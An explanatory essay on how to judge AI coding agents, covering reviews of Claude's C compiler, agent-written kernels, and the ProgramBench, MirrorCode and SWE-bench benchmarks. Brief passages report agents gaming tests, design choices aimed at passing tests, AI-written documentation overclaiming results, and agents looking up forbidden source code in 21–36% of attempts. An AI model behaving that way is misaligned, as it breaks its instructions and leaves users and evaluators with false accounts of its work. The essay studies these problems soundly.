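Shape of Code, whose author has written several industrial compilers, used harder inputs, taking examples of rare features and corner cases from a book on the C standard. The compiler handled complex numbers, unusual characters in names and awkward scoping rules. It did much worse with incorrect programs. C requires a compiler to report certain mistakes, such as arithmetic on a whole data structure or two conflicting declarations of one name, and this one failed to report many of them. Shape of Code blames the training data,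 which consists mostly of code that compiles. The agents' targets may also have contributed, since a compiler can build Linux even if it never rejects an incorrect program.

Someone who only read the code would have missed another fault. The compiler contains a routine for a standard optimization that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but in a few trials the optimization never took place. A reader can check this by compiling a short C program that repeats a calculation and looking at the resulting machine code.

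Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's documentation, claims more than Carlini's post. It describes the built-in assembler and linker as the default, lists PostgreSQL among the projects that pass all their tests with them, and mentions over 150 other projects that build. But Claude wrote all of the documentation except one paragraph, in which a human warns that nobody has validated the code and that the documentation may contain false claims.

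The kernel shows why the warning matters. In a test published on harshanu.space, the compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, and GCC handled only the 16-bit boot code and the files already in assembly language. The linker then stopped with about 40,784 errors because the compiler had written some of the kernel's internal tables incorrectly. Carlini may still have built Linux, as he claims, since he used GCC's assembler and linker in his video, but someone who followed the documentation could end up without a working kernel.

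The documentation lists some faults, including one that ordinary tests would probably miss. C has a keyword, `_Atomic`, for data that several parts of a program may change at the same time. The compiler accepts the keyword but treats the data as ordinary. A program that relies on it could compile, pass its tests, and fail only on the rare occasions when two changes collide.

### A speed test that also found a bug

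To measure speed, harshanu.space built SQLite with both compilers and ran the same 42 database operations on each version. The GCC version, built with optimization off, took 10.3 seconds. The version from Claude's compiler gave the same answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long. Raising the optimization level in Claude's compiler produced an identical file, because the compiler ignored the setting.

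The 737-fold slowdown comes almost entirely from one query, which took 158,000 times as long and accounted for 7,432 of the roughly 7,500 seconds. Without it, the slowdown would be something like tenfold. harshanu.space attributes the slow query to small delays adding up, with each of about a billion steps taking about ten times as long. That would make the whole query only about ten times slower, however many steps it has.

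A better clue is that GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds. No ordinary processor can run a billion steps of a database engine in that time, so GCC's version must have used a shortcut, such as looking values up in an index. The other version probably contained a mistake that stopped the shortcut from working. If so, the speed test found a bug that every check of the answers had missed, and better optimization alone would not have fixed the worst case.

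Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the source and the project's history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he called the result real progress and a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He mainly criticized several design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, where a human would have looked for a general solution. He expected the compiler to do poorly beyond its test suite and thought the reported bugs confirmed this. Shape of Code's results only partly fit that expectation, because rare features mostly worked and the failures were concentrated in one neglected area, invalid programs.

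Lattner's comparison is also fairer than the popular one with GCC, which set two weeks of work by Claude against 37 years by human engineers. Steve Sinofsky of Microsoft, quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that GCC already worked fully in 1987 for the C of that time. The later decades went into new processors, new features and better optimization.

### Six checks for an inspector

A person with one free day and some programming experience can do most of what these reviewers did. Each check can also make a program look better or worse than it is, which is why the table includes the last column.

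| Check | How to do it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build from a clean copy | Use a machine that has never held the project. Follow only the written instructions, and note the exact version. | One missing file can stop a good program, so find the cause before giving up. |
| Choose your own inputs | Write them down before you run anything. Include ordinary, rare and invalid ones. | Some failures involve inputs that no user would supply. |
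| List borrowed components | Read the list of dependencies, then remove outside tools such as GCC and see what stops working. | Good engineers borrow too. It matters most when someone has claimed otherwise. |
| Ask who wrote the tests | Find out which tests the agents could see and whether they had a reference program. | A program can do well on tests its agents saw and also do well elsewhere. |
| Measure speed | Time several jobs against an established program on the same machine. | A single extreme case can dominate the total. |
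| Add one feature and rerun everything | Pick the feature yourself, let an agent add it, and count the old tests that now fail. | One clean change may be luck. |

The last check is worth repeating if there is time. Judging by Carlini's own account, his compiler would probably have done badly on it, although it would have at least partly passed most of the others.

### The same checks on later kernels

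Agents have since attempted operating system kernels, which are harder to check than a compiler because fewer ready-made tests exist. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes how Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, wrote the core of a Windows-style kernel from scratch and got it to boot in an emulator in that time. The kernel passes all of its self-tests, but because those tests are part of the project, they are weaker evidence than running existing Windows programs would be.

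Gregory Kurtzer's *Ginux* used the stricter kind of test in October 2026. Ginux is a new kernel that runs existing Linux programs without changes. It can boot Rocky Linux 10, a complete Linux system that Kurtzer also founded, to the point where users can log in. Those programs had no special allowances for Ginux, so they are much better test inputs than anything its own agent could have written. However, Kurtzer chose the programs himself, and he describes the range of programs and hardware that work as narrow.

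OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote about 139,000 lines of code in 11 days for about $8,000, according to 虎嗅网's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026), a Chinese news report. Carlini's 16 agents produced less code for more than twice the money. But Kurtzer designed the architecture, set many checkpoints, and repeatedly corrected Codex when it went off course, while Carlini let the agents decide what to do next.

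Ginux gives only indirect evidence on whether a newer model could overcome the compiler's listed faults. The 16-bit problem never arose, because Ginux starts through UEFI, the modern replacement for the old startup process. On speed, Ginux reached a login in 12.9 seconds and Linux in 42.6, but Ginux already had its files in memory and did not have to load a kernel. In three short benchmarks, it came within about 20% of Linux. At least one of these was a processor test, which is weak evidence about the kernel because it spends nearly all its time in the benchmark program.

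Progress on regressions would matter most, and here the method changed along with the model. Kurtzer's agent reran earlier tests after each round of repairs, and Kurtzer refused to edit the code by hand. When the agent got something wrong, he gave it new directions, and it often deleted the faulty code and started again. With this method, the project reached a working system after 1,037 commits, which suggests that regressions did not stop it as they had stopped Carlini's agents near the end. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the better model and how much to Kurtzer. He reports that many failures produced output that looked believable but broke the rules Linux programs depend on, and that noticing them took experience with operating systems.

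## Reading what a benchmark counts as finished

Few people have Kurtzer's experience with operating systems, so most will judge an agent by its benchmark score. That score depends on the criterion for finished work as well as on the work itself. In SlopCodeBench, for example, agents keep extending their own code. Snorkel AI's results for the benchmark show GPT-6 Astra solving 69% of the steps under the most lenient of three criteria and 16% under the strictest. The gap can be even wider when agents rebuild whole programs, because each program has to pass hundreds of tests.

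### How ProgramBench tests a rebuilt program

ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, consists of 200 existing programs, from small command-line utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. For each one, the agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The agent then has to write source code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. It has no internet access and is limited to 1,000 steps and six hours.

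The median program has 770 hidden tests, with a range of 224 to 14,645. Another agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote about four fifths of these tests and took the rest from the projects' own test suites. It could read the original source code, and it kept adding tests for lines that no earlier test had run. In a sample of 100 programs, the finished tests ran a median of 86% of the lines, compared with 64% for the developers' own suites. In 12 projects whose developers had written tests of the whole program, the developers' tests did slightly better, averaging 66% against 62%.

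A test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right. When Yang and colleagues let the agent write tests without further checks, a dummy program that did nothing useful passed 18.5% of them. They added a tool that flags weak tests, such as those that only check whether the program exits without an error, and told the agent to rewrite them. This cut the dummy's pass rate to 3.7%. They then deleted the tests it still passed, along with any that the original program didn't pass every time.

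### Three verdicts on the same programs

ProgramBench counts a program as "resolved" if it passes every test and as "almost resolved" if it passes at least 95%. These are the launch results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Almost resolved | Resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.2% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 1.6% | 0% |
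| GPT 5.4 | 38.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 0% | 0% |

All nine models look equally incapable by the strictest measure, including GPT 5 mini, which passed 15.9% of tests on average. Opus 4.7 is ahead of Opus 4.6 in the middle column, by six programs to five, but slightly behind in the first column. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues warn against reading the first column to mean that Opus 4.7 had finished about half of the work, because the share of tests passed doesn't reliably track the share of functions that work. Suppose a tool has ten commands and 770 tests, 500 of them for its most complicated command. A version in which only that command works passes 65% of the tests, while a version in which only the other nine work passes 35%. If every command calculates the right answer but prints an extra blank line, the score could be zero.

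The share of tests passed also depends on how demanding the tests are. When Yang and colleagues introduced their check for weak tests, the four models they compared scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the same tasks, but their ranking didn't change. The share is therefore useful for comparing models on the same tests, but it doesn't measure how much of a program is finished.

### Why a perfect score is so rare

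Suppose a model has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.99^770, or about 0.04% (one attempt in 2,300). On average it fails about eight tests, far fewer than the 38 failures that an almost resolved program may have. The model would therefore fully resolve practically no programs, even though practically all of its attempts would count as almost resolved.

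To pass all 770 tests half the time, the model would need a 99.91% chance on each. So the strict score would stay close to zero while the model improved from 50% to 99% per test, then jump to 50% with less than one more point of improvement. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects to the threshold for this reason, pointing out that any benchmark can produce such a jump by bundling questions and failing the whole bundle for one mistake. The score also depends on the size of the bundle. At 99% per test, the model would get a perfect score 10.5% of the time on a program with 224 tests, but practically never on one with 14,645.

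Real failures are not independent, because a single mistake can break many tests. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to rebuild gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. One agent, running GPT-5.5, read the full list of gomplate's function groups at its fourth step but never mentioned six of them again. It left all six out of its program, and 126 tests failed as a result. The other agent, running the smaller model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read the correct definition of a function called `Seq` but wrote it with the wrong input and output types. It reworked that part of the program five times, repeating the mistake each time, and 25 of the 43 tests for `Seq` failed.

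Suppose failures cluster so that each mistake breaks 77 tests at once, but the model still passes 99% of tests on average. It then averages 7.7 failures per attempt, which is one mistake in every ten attempts, so it gets a perfect score about 90% of the time instead of 0.04%. The same average share of tests passed is therefore compatible with almost any rate of full solves.

To count the separate mistakes behind a score, someone has to sort the failed tests by cause, which is easier if the benchmark publishes each test's result.

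### The scores since May 2026

The first full solve of a ProgramBench task came less than a week after the benchmark's release. On May 12, Kilian Lieret, who helped create the benchmark, announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. That is one program out of 200, or 0.5%. At the higher setting, GPT-5.5 also almost resolved 27 programs (13.5%), according to Yang and colleagues' leaderboard.

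In October, BenchLM, a website that copies scores from other leaderboards, listed Claude Opus 5.5 as having almost resolved 141 of the programs, or 70.5%. The site gives conflicting accounts of how many programs the model fully resolved.

Vals AI, which evaluates models, is a better source for full solves. *Claude Fable 5.1*, from Vals AI, includes a score of 7.00%, with a margin of 1.81 points. The score is very probably the model's full-solve rate on ProgramBench. The margin matches the standard error for 14 successes in 200 tasks, which fits the size of the benchmark. The score ranks third out of 66.

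A ProgramBench score for the earlier Claude Fable 5 could belong to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards had a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, and a fallback can mean that Opus 4.8 answers instead. The safeguards may have triggered because the benchmark's instructions describe the task as reverse engineering, which attackers also do.

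The almost-resolved rate has risen much faster than the full-solve rate. The last twenty percent problem would produce this pattern, but so would steady improvement on every test, as the 99% example shows, or a few unfair tests in each program. Models can still finish some programming tasks despite the low full-solve rate. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026 on a benchmark of single repairs to existing projects.

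### Whether every program can be rebuilt

The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some of the tests are unfair because they cover behavior that an agent has no reasonable way to discover. In an extreme case, the original program might behave normally until someone types a secret string. If the string were ten random lowercase letters, an agent that tried 1,000 strings a second would need about 4,500 years to try all of the roughly 140 trillion possibilities.

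The essay also gives the real example of seqtk, one of the 200 programs, which processes genetic sequences. According to the essay, the tests cover two seqtk subcommands that the agent's documentation doesn't mention.

Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that every task has a solution, because the agent can run any command that a test uses and see the correct output. In their view, finding obscure behavior is part of the job, since the original developers also had to think about unusual cases. They also report that an audit of all 200 programs found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. In five programs, correct answers might have depended on details such as how a calculator rounds its results, but their inspection found no tests of such details.

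The first argument shows that a solution exists but not that an agent could find it, and in the secret string case it almost certainly couldn't. The audit is a better reply, but it conflicts with the essay's account of seqtk. If the essay is right, the audit missed at least one program and may have missed others.

One unfair program would only lower the highest possible score from 100% to 99.5%. A fairly small number of unfair tests could lower it much further if they were spread across many programs. If 0.4% of all tests were unfair and distributed at random, a program with 770 tests would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one, which would make the program impossible to resolve.

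Models have fully solved some of the programs since May, so the answer to the title's question is no for at least those programs. The solves don't show how many of the rest are possible. It is also unclear whether the successful models discovered every behavior or remembered some of it, since the programs are open source and a model may have seen their code in training. An undocumented subcommand would be much easier to reproduce for a model that remembered it.

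Another commenter on the essay found a task in which the original program failed 79 tests, about 10% of the total. Yang and colleagues delete such tests before grading, so a rebuilt program doesn't lose points for them. The failures still suggest that the agent writing the tests often misunderstood the program.

A comparison with human programmers would help more. Yang and colleagues guess that a typical task would take a person or team days, weeks or months, but they didn't ask anyone to try. If good programmers with plenty of time also missed a few tests on nearly every program, a model's score of zero would mean very little.

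### MirrorCode and the one failed test

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a similar benchmark with METR. In April, METR announced early results in Rein (2026), *MirrorCode*, and in June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the full set of 25 programs. As in ProgramBench, the agent has no internet access and works from documentation and a program it can run but not read. It must reproduce the program's normal output and error messages exactly, and it solves a task only if it passes every test.

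The main difference is that a MirrorCode agent can see most of the tests and run its code against them without limit. Epoch AI hides the rest, 34% on average, to catch programs that work only on the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined those features. The agents did nearly perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was wider for larger programs.

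One of MirrorCode's targets is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that rebuilding it without AI would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch describes the task as solved, but a footnote adds that the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The remaining test involved an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates.

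Opus 4.7 passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is a failure under MirrorCode's rule. A table that listed only full solves would not distinguish this result from a program that didn't start, and would seriously understate what Opus 4.7 had done. Epoch's description, "near-perfect", is more informative, but readers can judge it only because the footnote identifies the failed test. The score would have been the same if the failure had been in a command that every user needs.

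At launch, Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch's regularly updated leaderboard now uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Each model attempts every program three times in each of two programming languages, usually Go and Ada, for a total of 90 attempts. Each attempt is limited to 10 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and seven days.

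Epoch still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved, and warns that leaderboard scores aren't comparable with those in its paper. The paper used all 25 programs, tried six languages on the small and medium ones, and set no time limit. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The leaderboard's one-week limit would have stopped it. A model could therefore score lower on the leaderboard than in the paper because of the new rules.

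### Memory and copying

MirrorCode's programs are also mostly public, so models have probably seen much of the original code in training. Epoch screened the programs for signs that models had memorized them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did, so Epoch thinks memorization wasn't the main reason for the results, though it doesn't rule out that memorization helped. Epoch keeps three of the 25 programs private.

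Yang and colleagues studied the same question by having agents write in a different language from the original. If the agents had mostly been repeating remembered code, their scores should have dropped. Scores for the two Opus models did fall, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. This is weak evidence against memorization, since a model can translate code it remembers, but it makes simple copying a less likely explanation for most of the models' scores.

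An agent with internet access can copy a program's source code. When Yang and colleagues allowed access but told the agents not to look up the source code, a panel of AI judges found cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The judges often disagreed, partly because it was unclear whether reading the code of a borrowed library counted as cheating. Yang and colleagues therefore blocked internet access, and a program flagged for cheating can't count as resolved even if it passes every test. According to Snorkel AI (2026), Yang and colleagues have since described agents gaming the benchmark even without internet access.

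### Why Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one and 56% on the other

Both benchmarks require every test to pass, yet Claude Opus 4.7 resolved none of ProgramBench's programs and led MirrorCode with 56%. The choice of programs probably explains part of the difference. Epoch selected its programs for fairness, while Yang and colleagues consider it fair to test any consistent behavior of the original. They argue that no general rule can separate meaningful behavior from accidental detail, because the eighth decimal place may be irrelevant in one program and essential in another that calculates a satellite's path. This is reasonable, but it means a ProgramBench agent may have to copy the original's quirks and even its bugs.

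Money may explain another part. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on a ProgramBench task, and the gotree attempt cost 66 times as much. However, agents submitted their programs before ProgramBench's limits stopped them in 98% of attempts, and GPT 5.4 typically did so after only 17 commands. Yang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the number of steps and the score.

The agents may have stopped early because they couldn't tell that anything was missing. An agent on MirrorCode can run the visible tests, see that 40 have failed, and keep working. On ProgramBench it has to think of its own tests, and if it never tries an option, it won't learn that it got that option wrong.

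Chen and colleagues' results support this explanation. They had one agent explore the original program and write a detailed description before a second agent wrote any code. With this setup, the share of tests passed rose by between 6.9% and 21.3% for the four models. The models and tests were unchanged, so part of the original shortfall came from how the agents had organized their work.

The published scores are not enough to separate these causes. Researchers could test them directly by showing agents two thirds of ProgramBench's tests, giving them MirrorCode's budget, and grading them on the remaining third. If full solves became common, most of the programs were possible all along and the agents had lacked feedback or effort. If full solves stayed rare, someone would still have to check whether the failed tests were fair before blaming the models.

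Until then, MirrorCode is the better guide to how well AI can replace an old program that has a good test suite, and ProgramBench is the better guide when the program has only a manual.

### One success in three attempts, or three in three

A model that fully solves a task on one attempt may fail on the next. If it succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all k succeed (pass^k) is p^k. For p = 0.8 and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 0.2^3 = 0.992 and pass^3 is 0.8^3 = 0.512. The same model can therefore look almost perfect or unreliable, depending on which figure its developers report.

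Real tasks vary in difficulty, so an average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, or pass^3, the chance that all three do. Suppose two models both average 80%. One solves each task on 80% of attempts, while the other always solves the same 80% of tasks and never the rest. The first has a pass@3 of 99.2% and a pass^3 of 51.2%, but both figures are 80% for the second. Retrying after a failure therefore makes sense with the first model and wastes money with the second.

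Some leaderboards report both measures. CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* covers three attempts at each of 151 repair tasks and by default ranks agents by pass@3. The best agent in June 2026 had a pass@3 of 37.7%, meaning it solved 57 tasks at least once. Ranking by pass^3 would favor agents that solve the same tasks every time. For the DeepSWE benchmark, Epoch AI instead reports pass@1, the share of individual attempts that succeed, averaged over four runs. It counts timeouts as failures but excludes attempts interrupted by the model provider's technical problems. MirrorCode's leaderboard also averages over attempts.

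A high pass@3 is useful only to someone who can recognize the successful attempt. A benchmark's hidden tests can identify it, but a customer who gets three different programs may have no such tests. A customer who picks one at random still has an 80% chance of getting a good one. With a reference program, the customer can run all three against it and keep the one that differs least.

### Choosing a completion criterion

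The share of tests passed is usually the most useful measure for comparing models, as long as they all face the same tests with the same budget. It can show progress while every model still has a full-solve rate of zero. Once the best models pass nearly all the tests, the full-solve rate separates them better, provided someone has checked that the tests are fair.

Someone replacing a program that other software depends on should start with the strict criterion, because that software may rely on the exact wording of an error message. They should then read the failed tests. A laboratory that never edits dates in its data could reasonably use the gotree copy that failed one test, but a laboratory that edits them every day should first test the date-editing command thoroughly.

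The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on how often the agent has to succeed. A company that needs one rebuilt program can pay for several attempts and keep the best, so pass@k is the relevant figure if the company has a good way to check them. If the agent will handle a new repair every night unsupervised, any failure matters, and pass^k is more relevant. Even a model that succeeds 99% of the time, independently each night, has only about a 74% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure.

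## Checking a passing grade against the project's maintainers

An agent that repairs a project's code every night also has to satisfy the project's maintainers, because nobody benefits from a repair until a maintainer accepts it. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for such repairs, grades them with tests instead of maintainers. Researchers have checked these grades by showing passing repairs to maintainers and by looking for mistakes in the tests that models kept failing.

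### How SWE-bench grades a repair

Each SWE-bench task starts from a problem that someone reported and a programmer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). A script then runs two groups of hidden tests. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, one group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other group passes before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break code that already worked. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

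The tests for the fix come from the original programmer's pull request, so nobody has to write new tests to grade the agent's work, or read its code. But the programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so a bad patch may pass them and a good patch may fail.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of them, with three people looking at each, and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10% of the remaining tasks had errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

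### Patches that pass but do not work

In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the agent must change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the human programmer's fix converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. They would fail for anyone who had entered the password as a number, such as 1234.

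Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found this example by strengthening the tests. They had a language model write plausible but faulty patches, then had a model write new tests to catch the ones that the existing tests missed. Of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, 2,184, or about one in five, failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

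The accuracy of these figures depends on the new tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required patches to match details of the human fix. They did this before counting the 2,184 failures, but any such test they missed would have made a good patch count as a failure.

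### What maintainers did with passing patches

A patch can also work and still be unacceptable to the project. For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models ranged from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the second half of 2025.

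The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each pull request. But they couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks on the old code, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

METR mixed in 47 pull requests by human programmers, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The four maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human pull requests as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they didn't consider the rejected ones bad work. Reviewers evidently disagree about the last details, and a model shouldn't lose points for that disagreement.

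METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its normalized score is 34/68, or 50%, meaning they accept its work half as often as work the projects actually merged. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 pull requests. A plausible range is about 55% to 80%, which would put the normalized score in this example anywhere from 62% down to 43%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

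On average, the models' test pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the normalized rate at which maintainers would merge their patches. Without normalization, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that out of 100 tasks, the models passed the tests on about 58 and the maintainers accepted the patches for about 23. Normalization raises the 23 to 33, which means maintainers would reject the patches for about 24 of the 58 passing tasks, or 42%. METR describes this share as roughly half.

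To check whether maintainers were refusing good patches over minor problems, METR also counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human pull requests met this standard. The normalized scores were still only about half of the test scores.

### Why maintainers refused them

The maintainers gave a main reason for most refusals. The least serious reason was poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. A more serious one was breaking other code, and the most serious was failing to solve the reported problem even though the tests passed.

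Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a quality fault that no test of the program's current behavior could catch. They work at Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, and their benchmark uses criteria written by the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will be saved. The maintainer considers this a reason to reject the code.

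The mix of reasons for rejection differed by model in METR's study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed and had only quality faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in that area.

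These changes matter for a claim that the blog Entropic Thoughts drew from METR's data, that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. A patch that fails the tests and a patch that only needs tidying both count as refusals, so a model can improve a lot without gaining many acceptances. The claim that test scores are rising faster than acceptance isn't well supported either. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalized acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had led the field at their release. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence on trends weak, and five models are too few to establish one.

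METR also used the results to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The exact numbers are shaky because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long, but METR is confident that the tests give a much longer horizon than the maintainers' judgments do.

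METR says explicitly that these results don't show the models were unable to write acceptable patches. Each agent made one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality faults. The study is strong evidence for the measurement claim, since the tests missed faults that mattered to maintainers, but it does not settle the capability claim. To test that claim, researchers could give the maintainers' comments to the agents and count how many revised patches the maintainers accepted in the second or third round.

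### A smaller study of larger changes

SWE-bench patches are short. In METR's sample, the human-written patches changed about 17 lines on average. For its earlier study, in August 2025, METR used 18 tasks whose human-written solutions changed over 500 lines on average. The tasks came from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis, and each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours.

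An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers read one pull request for each of 15 tasks and looked for five kinds of fault: wrong behavior, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other problems with the code. Every pull request had at least three of the five, so none could be merged as it was.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, two had other quality problems and one did not work properly. With so few cases, the result is compatible with the March study. If maintainers refused half of all passing patches, they would still refuse four out of four about 6% of the time. The researchers were also judging pull requests to other people's projects by comparing them with the human versions, which may have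 made them stricter or more lenient than the maintainers.

None of the pull requests was mergeable, but METR estimated that a person would need only 26 minutes on average to finish one of the four that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. An agent can also add most of the missing parts when asked. METR notes that many smaller projects have lower standards for documentation and testing, so an agent's first attempt would be acceptable there more often.

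### When the tests reject a good patch

A benchmark can also understate what a model can do. By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

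The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. One task, involving the Python code checker pylint, is to produce diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task. An agent could produce correct diagrams and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

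In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't mention. One task comes from a pull request in which a human programmer fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply only to tasks that were hard for o3. They amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and there may be more among those that OpenAI did not audit.

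OpenAI's audit also bears on METR's March study, which assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found a good patch for only one of the tasks. Both results can be right, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and because a bad patch can fail an unfair test. Still, 27 tasks are too few to rule out that the tests reject good patches several times more often. If they do, the true gap between the tests and the maintainers is smaller than METR reported.

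OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so some of those may be broken too.

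Most of the faults again led to wrong failures: tests were too strict, or instructions left out a requirement or misled the agent. But some tests checked too little and could pass an incomplete patch, so correcting a benchmark can lower a model's score as well as raise it. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named them in only 4.1%.

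A failure can also result from the harness, the set of tools a model works with. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran several models on SWE-bench Pro with a harness that offers only a command line. GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% of the tasks this way and 50.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Someone who saw only the lower score would have blamed the model for failures that a different harness prevented.

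### What the last unsolved tasks measure

Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are so unfair that nobody can pass them. A model that solves 60% of the fair tasks fails 190 of them and all 25 unfair ones, so the unfair tasks account for only 12% of its failures. A much better model that solves 99% of the fair tasks fails about five of them plus the same 25, so the unfair tasks account for five-sixths of its failures. Its score of 94% suggests that it still struggles with the hardest tasks, but it has almost no room left to improve on this benchmark.

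In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) checked the whole SWE-bench Pro benchmark, and in October they released a corrected version with 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of them (99.4%). In July, OpenAI had put the best score on the old version at 80.3%.

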